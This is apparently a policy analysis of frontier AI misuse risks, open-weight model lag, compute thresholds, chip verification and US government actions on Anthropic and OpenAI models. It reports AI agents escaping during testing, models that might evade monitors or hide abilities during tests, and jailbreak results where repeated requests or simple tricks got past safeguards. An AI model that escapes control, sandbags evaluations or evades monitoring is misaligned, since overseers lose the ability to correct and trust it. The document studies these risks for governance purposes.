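The main fear in biology is that AI could let untrained people do laboratory work that normally takes years to learn. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that usually screen for dangerous biology requests.

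Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its 95% interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. There were some signs that AI helped, since the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the ones it failed to finish. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

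This is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn novices into competent virologists. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, and the models often recommended the wrong materials. But the trial is weaker evidence about late-2026 models. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the trial ended, and the best model is now ahead of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 20 months of progress at the recent rate. The trial also didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills the novices lacked.

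Developers have since become more cautious. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching its "High" threshold for biology. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of two thresholds, for help with existing chemical or biological weapons. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees with that judgment but doubts that such tests would warn of a sudden jump. The thresholds are also judgments about what a model knows and can do, so repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would be a better test of what people can do with one.

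Open-weight models are catching up in biology too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was only a few months behind leading American models on biology and hacking tasks and refused none of the dangerous ones.

However, a biological attack requires more than a model. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and 94% still failed. A malicious novice would also have to obtain the equipment and materials. Suppliers can check who is buying them, and those checks work equally well whether the buyer got advice from a frontier model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

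### How long the delay lasts

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because time had passed. The lag is longer for hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on an Epoch AI index of hacking skill, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October.

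The table shows these figures alongside an average from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and two rounds of AISI tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| General (average, January to May) | Best available | 4 |
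| Hacking, short tasks (July) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Hacking, simulated networks (July) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Hacking, Epoch AI's index (October) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Hacking, newer simulated networks (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

The three-month and six-to-seven-month figures differ partly because they refer to different models: Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out nearly three weeks after Epoch AI published its hacking estimate. The figures also measure different skills. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that open-weight models know almost as much about security as closed ones but are less reliable over long operations. AISI's July results fit this, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on whole networks than on short tasks.

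However, open-weight models sometimes lag behind closed models less in hacking than in overall ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), finds the model comparable to closed models from December 2025 in overall ability and from February 2026 in hacking. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Developers can evidently train for hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws in controlled environments.

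Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models lag, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

The ability then spreads further as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, a frontier model's new hacking ability would reach well-equipped criminals in about six months and owners of a good gaming computer about six months later.

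### How much distillation explains

American officials think much of this speed comes from copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. In September three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. An unnamed American official in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one of several factors.

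A rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers have some advantage beyond general progress in training methods. If methods improve threefold a year, six months of progress reduces the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 1.7, so a company six months behind would still need almost 60% of the compute that the leader used. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, twofold to sixfold a year, gives 41–71%. A developer that matches the leader six months later with much less compute than this must have another advantage, possibly distillation, published research or training that concentrates on fewer skills.

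Moonshot may instead have more compute than outsiders think. Besides alleging distillation, Kratsios alleged that the company had access to advanced Nvidia chips that are subject to US export controls. If it did, those chips could also explain Kimi K3's success.

Both sides have cited the hacking results. NIST, the American standards agency, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on AISI's 32-step network, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, which would explain why its general scores were so much better than its hacking scores. But Moonshot might have put less effort into the model's hacking ability.

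GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation alone. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, so rivals could not easily have bought its answers in bulk. Yet Blanco (2026, *GLM-5.3*) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai may have learned from other American models, but its own training on hacking tasks probably contributed a good deal.

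Companies outside China also distil. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that Elon Musk seemingly admitted in court that xAI distils OpenAI's models. In July, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter defending distillation as a widely used technique. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign and instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. An effective crackdown would help show how much distillation matters. If it is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, they should fall further behind within a few months.

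### Would limiting the largest sites delay misuse?

A limit on large sites can only delay abilities that no model has yet. If every site the size of Colossus 2 closed tomorrow, people could still run their copies of GLM-5.3 on a single server, so that model's abilities would remain available.

How long a limit would delay the misuse of open-weight models depends on how much their developers rely on progress at the frontier. Suppose that, without a limit, an American company would create a new ability in January 2028 and an open-weight model would match it in July. Suppose also that limiting the largest US sites would delay the company by nine months, to October. The table shows what happens if each month of delay at the frontier delays the open-weight developer by a month, half a month or not at all.

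| Delay passed on | Open-weight model arrives | Head start for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| All | April 2029 | 6 months |
| Half | Mid-November 2028 | 6 weeks |
| None | July 2028 | None |

In the first case, the limit delays misuse by the full nine months, and defenders keep their head start. In the second, the limit delays misuse by four and a half months, but defenders lose most of their head start. In the last, the limit does nothing to prevent misuse, and the public gets the ability three months before the American company does.

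If distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, they can't get far ahead of the models they copy, and most of the delay would reach them too. If they mostly rely on their own training, much less of it would. The evidence points somewhere between these two cases. 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026* quotes Lambert as surprised that closed developers' much greater compute had not given them a growing lead over open-weight ones. This suggests that having somewhat less compute sets a developer back less than one might expect, at least on established benchmarks.

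A limit that also bound China, like the one in MIRI's treaty, would avoid most of this problem because it would slow everyone who might publish a model. So an international limit on training could delay new kinds of misuse considerably, but an American limit on giant data centres would be a much less reliable way to delay them. The American limit might even help attackers if it left defenders with less compute and no head start.

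Attackers with more chips can attack more targets at once. But a few hundred rented chips are enough for a large criminal operation, and a cap on gigawatt sites wouldn't stop criminals from renting them. A hostile state could go much further with a giant site of its own, but an American limit wouldn't affect that site.

### Access controls and stronger defences

The alternative is to control who can use the most dangerous models while repairing the systems they could attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked with Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before criminals had anything similar. The head start lasted less than five months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards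 64–100% of the time but never got past Claude's.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI found much the same weakness in another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when testers asked a few more times. Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. But once people can download a model, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor or ban them.

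Closed models can also be misused. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also filters requests, watches for suspicious accounts and reserves Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for approved users. Even when these controls fail to prevent misuse, they make it slower and riskier for the attacker.

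Access controls also hinder defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues volunteers who maintain free software, and small security teams, need advanced tools as much as the few organisations that developers of closed models approve. This is a good reason to approve more defenders quickly, but a weaker reason to publish the weights, because publication gives every attacker the same tools on the same day.

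In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to strengthen their defences. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from malicious people. I agree for abilities that open-weight models already have, but for a new one, a delay of four to seven months is long enough to fix many flaws.

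Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and the Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can itself help attackers until then. AI therefore makes fast updates more urgent. Organisations that update slowly will be in most danger, because a six-month head start gives little protection to, for example, a hospital that takes a year to replace old software.

Compute is useful to defenders. AISI's attempts on its simulated network cost about $85 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, a software company can afford to attack its own products thousands of times before release. Attackers pay the same prices, but the company can fix the flaws it finds, and attackers can't use a flaw once it has been fixed everywhere.

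Access controls and faster repairs are therefore a better response to the misuse of AI for hacking than a limit on large data centres. The case is less clear for biology. Software companies can fix a flaw in days, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and distribute, so a head start of a few months would help defenders far less. Controls on laboratory materials would help, as would keeping the most capable biology models closed. But if a future model could reliably guide a novice through the whole process, and an open-weight copy were likely to follow within months, the safest time to act would be before anyone trained it. The strongest misuse argument for an international limit on training therefore concerns biological abilities that, on the evidence so far, models do not have.

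## Whether oversight can be attached to large compute

A government that wants to supervise AI development, or stop some of it, needs something its officials can find and count. Training methods are hard to track because they spread through papers and job changes. In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Egan, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that they also spread through conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Egan argues that compute is much easier to control because it is physical and comes through a narrow, specialised supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars, take about two years to build and show up in satellite images.

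Control over chips seems to constrain developers. Egan cites the chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who complained that its problem was bans on chip shipments, not money. But Egan also warns that heavy restrictions encourage other countries to build supply chains outside American control, so the restrictions could become less effective the more Washington uses them.

A satellite image also doesn't show what a data centre's chips are computing, so training a dangerous model looks the same as answering customers' questions. Lawmakers have therefore mostly tied legal duties to training runs rather than to data centres.

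### The thresholds now in law

Three laws use a compute threshold, a quantity of training compute above which legal duties apply.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |
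| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise for the state the catastrophic risks of using their models internally | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

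None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training. The European threshold is only a presumption, so a developer can argue that a model above it is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the European and Californian laws. It covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Such harm falls far short of extinction, so someone who thinks MIRI's fears are far-fetched could still support the duties these laws impose.

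The thresholds are small compared with the new sites' computing capacity. At 35% of peak speed, 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform about 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The first row below shows how long they would take to reach each threshold at that speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500,000 | 5 hours | 2 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 33 days |
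| 10,000 | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 11 months | 9 years |

A site the size of Colossus 2 could train about 40 models at California's threshold in ninety days. But a cluster with less than 1% as many chips could pass the European threshold in about a month. The laws therefore don't single out the giant sites, and a developer that never uses a gigawatt data centre could still have to comply.

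### A first filter with growing holes

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler made the standard case for basing oversight on training compute. Compute correlates roughly with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. They argued that no other measure has all these advantages. They wanted regulators to use compute only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then determine what precautions each of those models needed.

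Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Llama 3 8B took about a fifth of the compute, according to a common rule of thumb that multiplies parameters by training tokens by six.

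In 2024 the debate over compute thresholds was largely about future models, since few if any had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a filter has held up better than the specific thresholds written into the laws.

The first change was the growing use of reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the compute used for this and for later fine-tuning towards its threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by moving compute from pretraining to those stages. But training compute doesn't include the compute used to run the finished model, so allowing a model a hundred times as much reasoning doesn't change its legal status, even though such reasoning contributed a lot to the July attack.

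Better algorithms have made the thresholds even less effective. Egan reports that the training compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. By spring 2028, a developer could then match the capability of a model that just crossed California's threshold when SB 53 took effect, while staying under Europe's tenfold lower threshold.

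Distillation can shorten the time it takes to match a leading model with less compute. DeepSeek released R1 little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance, and many people believe it drew on OpenAI's know-how. R1's base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. A student model's total doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher.

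The strongest evidence against the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. The models below the threshold included some that advanced the frontier. He added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic can't see its rivals' training data, so his statement is better evidence about Claude than about OpenAI's models.

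Anthropic's largest models may still be above SB 53's compute threshold. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said "most", so Mythos and Fable could have used more. SB 53 would then still apply to Anthropic, because a company that has trained one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework if its revenue is high enough. But Anthropic would not have to publish a report with each new model below the threshold, however capable the model was.

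Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That disclosure also promotes Anthropic's efficiency. The change would close the present gap. On Egan's figure, though, models as good as those that needed 10²⁶ FLOP this year would fall below a 10²⁵ threshold in early 2029.

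backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for most proposed treaties that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. About 9,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and manufacturers had sold more than 2,000 times that capacity by the end of 2025. But the owner of 9,000 chips would also need Anthropic's methods, which Anthropic found by running a great many experiments on far more compute. The worry is therefore strongest if those methods leak, or if governments encourage developers to publish them.

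### Companies and capabilities as triggers

If most of a company's compute goes into experiments, a law can count the company's total compute instead of only what the final training run uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes something similar, placing duties on companies that spend very large sums on AI research. A company could not avoid those duties by training a smaller model, because its research budget would still be very large.

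Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, go further and would limit the compute a company spends on making AI more capable. Deciding what counts is difficult because a company could, for example, describe an experiment on better training methods as product development. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, since they think wrongly restricting a harmless activity is better than missing one that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that use little compute.

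The simplest version would count everything a company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt narrow safety research and service to outside customers, though they accept that some exemptions may have to be dropped if officials find them too hard to judge. With these exemptions, companies could use their remaining chips to make AI safer, and outside access would spread both the power of the models and knowledge of what they can do.

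A limit on research compute needs figures that companies don't usually publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three sets: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own figures and plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures. With similar figures from other developers, legislators could at least tell whether the limit would restrict what those developers do.

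The other alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. OpenAI's framework has three capability tiers for each of several dangers. The top tier for hacking uses the same two tests as the "Critical" threshold that Astra met in September. For loss of control, a model reaches the middle tier if it handles complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. It reaches the top tier if it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

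These tiers describe the danger far better than a FLOP count does, but testers may be least able to recognise a model in the upper tiers, because a model that can evade its monitors might also hide that ability in a test. OpenAI sensibly treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. But it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, which makes them a weak basis for a legal penalty.

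Capability tests also come late, because developers can't test a model until it exists. OpenAI's agents escaped in July while the company was testing them. But developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, so there is still a good reason to keep a compute threshold as the first filter, provided that somebody keeps lowering it.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

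OpenAI has proposed a measure that becomes available between those two points, after pretraining but before a model learns to act as an agent. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki argued that developers should use perplexity (the loss described earlier, on a different scale) to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. In Kaplan's summary, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

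Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the plan eight days later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their principles that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

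Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP. If a developer finds a way to get the same result with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold misses the model, but a perplexity threshold still catches it because its loss is just as low. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, without being sure it is the right measure. McCandlish's disclosure two weeks later strengthened that argument.

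Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that it omits reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which also had roughly equal losses. If Anthropic's points are comparable to those on Epoch AI's index, the 22-point gap between their scores represents about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, and a limit on loss would have missed all of it.

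Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time while a limit held to find better ways to train.

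Mowshowitz also warns that companies' scores may not be comparable, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain point out, and a competitor could hardly run the same test. Mowshowitz thinks this matters little at first, because the trend within one company's models is already informative. It would matter a great deal for a limit shared by all companies, which would need a secret test set run by a referee they all trusted.

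Kaplan is right that loss would make a bad limit by itself, though Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan suggests tracking overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Loss would be more useful as an alarm. If it were unexpectedly low, a developer could be required to bring in outside evaluators before starting reinforcement learning. Companies could still game an alarm, but they would gain less from it, since setting it off would lead to a review rather than force them to give up the model.

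### Checking what the chips are doing

All these rules depend on figures from the developers themselves. Governments have several ways to check them, or to restrict the hardware directly.

Reports from cloud companies on their large customers could reveal who is training a frontier model, but not who is misusing one. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required the owners of clusters faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, to report them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. At $3 an hour for each H100, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $24 million, so a cloud company would easily notice it. Running 1,200 agents for four days costs about $70,000, and a criminal could spread that over several cloud companies because agents don't need to be in the same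 building.

Location checks are meant to detect smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after four milliseconds must have come from within 400 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. If a chip sold to Singapore were really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips that American companies export.

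The method is cheap and reveals no trade secrets. But it doesn't show who is using the chip or for what, so it wouldn't expose a Chinese developer that legally rented compute in Malaysia.

A cap on cluster size is easier to verify than a limit on training, but it would have to be very low. A government would have to cap clusters at about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of Colossus 2, to make a 10²⁶ FLOP training run take a year. MIRI's proposed treaty sets a far lower cap of 16 H100-equivalents because it aims to stop much smaller runs. The cap would also have to treat linked sites as one, since developers can train a model across several data centres. Neither a ban on gigawatt sites nor the local moratoria that some American towns have adopted would do much alone.

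Rival states would need stronger evidence than a declaration. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep records of its training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check that the fingerprints match. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of a site's chips were doing secret work, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, that 1% could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven months, so inspectors who visited every quarter would probably catch the run before it finished.

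This works only at sites that inspectors know about and with chips that nobody has tampered with. The smaller a secret cluster is, the harder it is to find. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 8.5 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres can supply. To find a cluster that small, inspectors would have to trace chip sales and rely on informants as well as satellites.

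### Different triggers for rogue AI and misuse

For rogue AI, the best trigger for oversight is a company's total compute or research spending. Companies that run tens of thousands of agents at once are easy to identify from their compute, even if each of their models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Because the worst incidents of 2026 began during testing, supervisors need to know what a company's internal agents are doing, whether its monitors cover them and how quickly it can stop them. Capability tests, especially tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, can then determine how strict the precautions should be.

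SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but it defines those developers by the size of a single training run. A threshold based on total research compute would close the gap McCandlish described and would not need lowering every time someone found a better algorithm. It would miss an agent that went rogue on a few rented servers, but such an agent would be running a weaker, publicly available model and could run far fewer copies of itself.

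The risk of misuse depends much more on what a model can do than on who trained it or how many chips they used. Compute rules help mainly against hostile states. Testing a closed model's capabilities before release can show whether it needs identity checks and restricted access, and governments have begun asking to examine models at that stage. An open-weight model has to be tested before its weights are published.

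Governments need verification between states only if they want to limit training itself, whether because they fear a rogue system or a biological ability that no model yet has. Verification is well suited to this now, because frontier developers still need large clusters for their experiments. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a run that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,250 in two years, and those chips would draw roughly one megawatt. At that rate, inspectors for a treaty that took several years to negotiate would have to find much smaller sites than the ones they had trained for.

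## How the arguments have moved governments

The Trump administration has promoted the AI buildout since its first week in office, and since spring 2026 it has also restricted access to particular models. Officials want more data centres so that America stays ahead of China, and they restrict models to keep hacking tools from criminals and foreign spies. Congress has given loss of control more attention than the administration has, and the sponsors of several bills cite the July attack on Hugging Face.

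### Building as a race

Trump hosted the Stargate announcement at the White House the day after his inauguration. In July 2025 he signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order to speed up permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It revoked a January 2025 order in which President Biden had offered federal land for large data centres, on conditions that included evaluating the national security implications of models developed there. So for about six months, federal policy tied some oversight of models to the sites where they were developed. Trump's order uses a site's size only to decide whether it qualifies for faster permits.

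Trump still describes AI as a race. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was ahead of China "by a lot". He concluded that America should keep going at full speed, although a large lead would leave room for the precautions Amodei wants.

### Early access for the government

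Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 complicated this policy. Transformer cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to the model. Officials apparently feared that its hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic had too little compute to serve more customers as well as the government. Compute contributed to this restriction because it was scarce, and more data centres would have eased the shortage.

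In May the administration invited technology executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order on frontier models, then cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly derailed it. The most prominent objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Some critics also feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the government's early-access period from 90 days to 30.

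This is fairly direct evidence that the competition argument changed a decision, although it depends on reports of private calls. The change probably did little for America's research lead, since training can continue during a review.

The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
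2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order's stated concern is hacking capability. It does not mention training compute or data centres, and it cites no incident. It states that nothing in this process authorises compulsory licensing.

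Early access can help against misuse by giving defenders a head start. It would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. The order's other main provisions are also better suited to countering misuse than rogue AI. The order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can work together to fix software flaws, and calls on officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures are close to the investment in resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

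### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

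The letter relied on two legal grounds, both of which fit a concern about misuse. The first was a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the technology.

The government has not published its evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without any bypass.

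Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. If so, publishing even a summary of that evaluation would have helped outsiders judge whether the risk justified withdrawing a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use.

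The remedy was also much broader than the stated danger. Concern about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a law firm's software supplier in Canada. One American customer with Canadian employees, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the letter. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies three times since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export, and that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

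Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reports speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. That earlier dispute makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't prove it.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

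OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the government had asked for this instead of the open launch OpenAI had planned. Officials approved a wider release in July. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic made the voluntary system compulsory in practice.

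The order of events alone would not prove that, since OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Kessler's testimony is better evidence. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that hears this from the official in charge of export controls has a strong reason to cooperate voluntarily.

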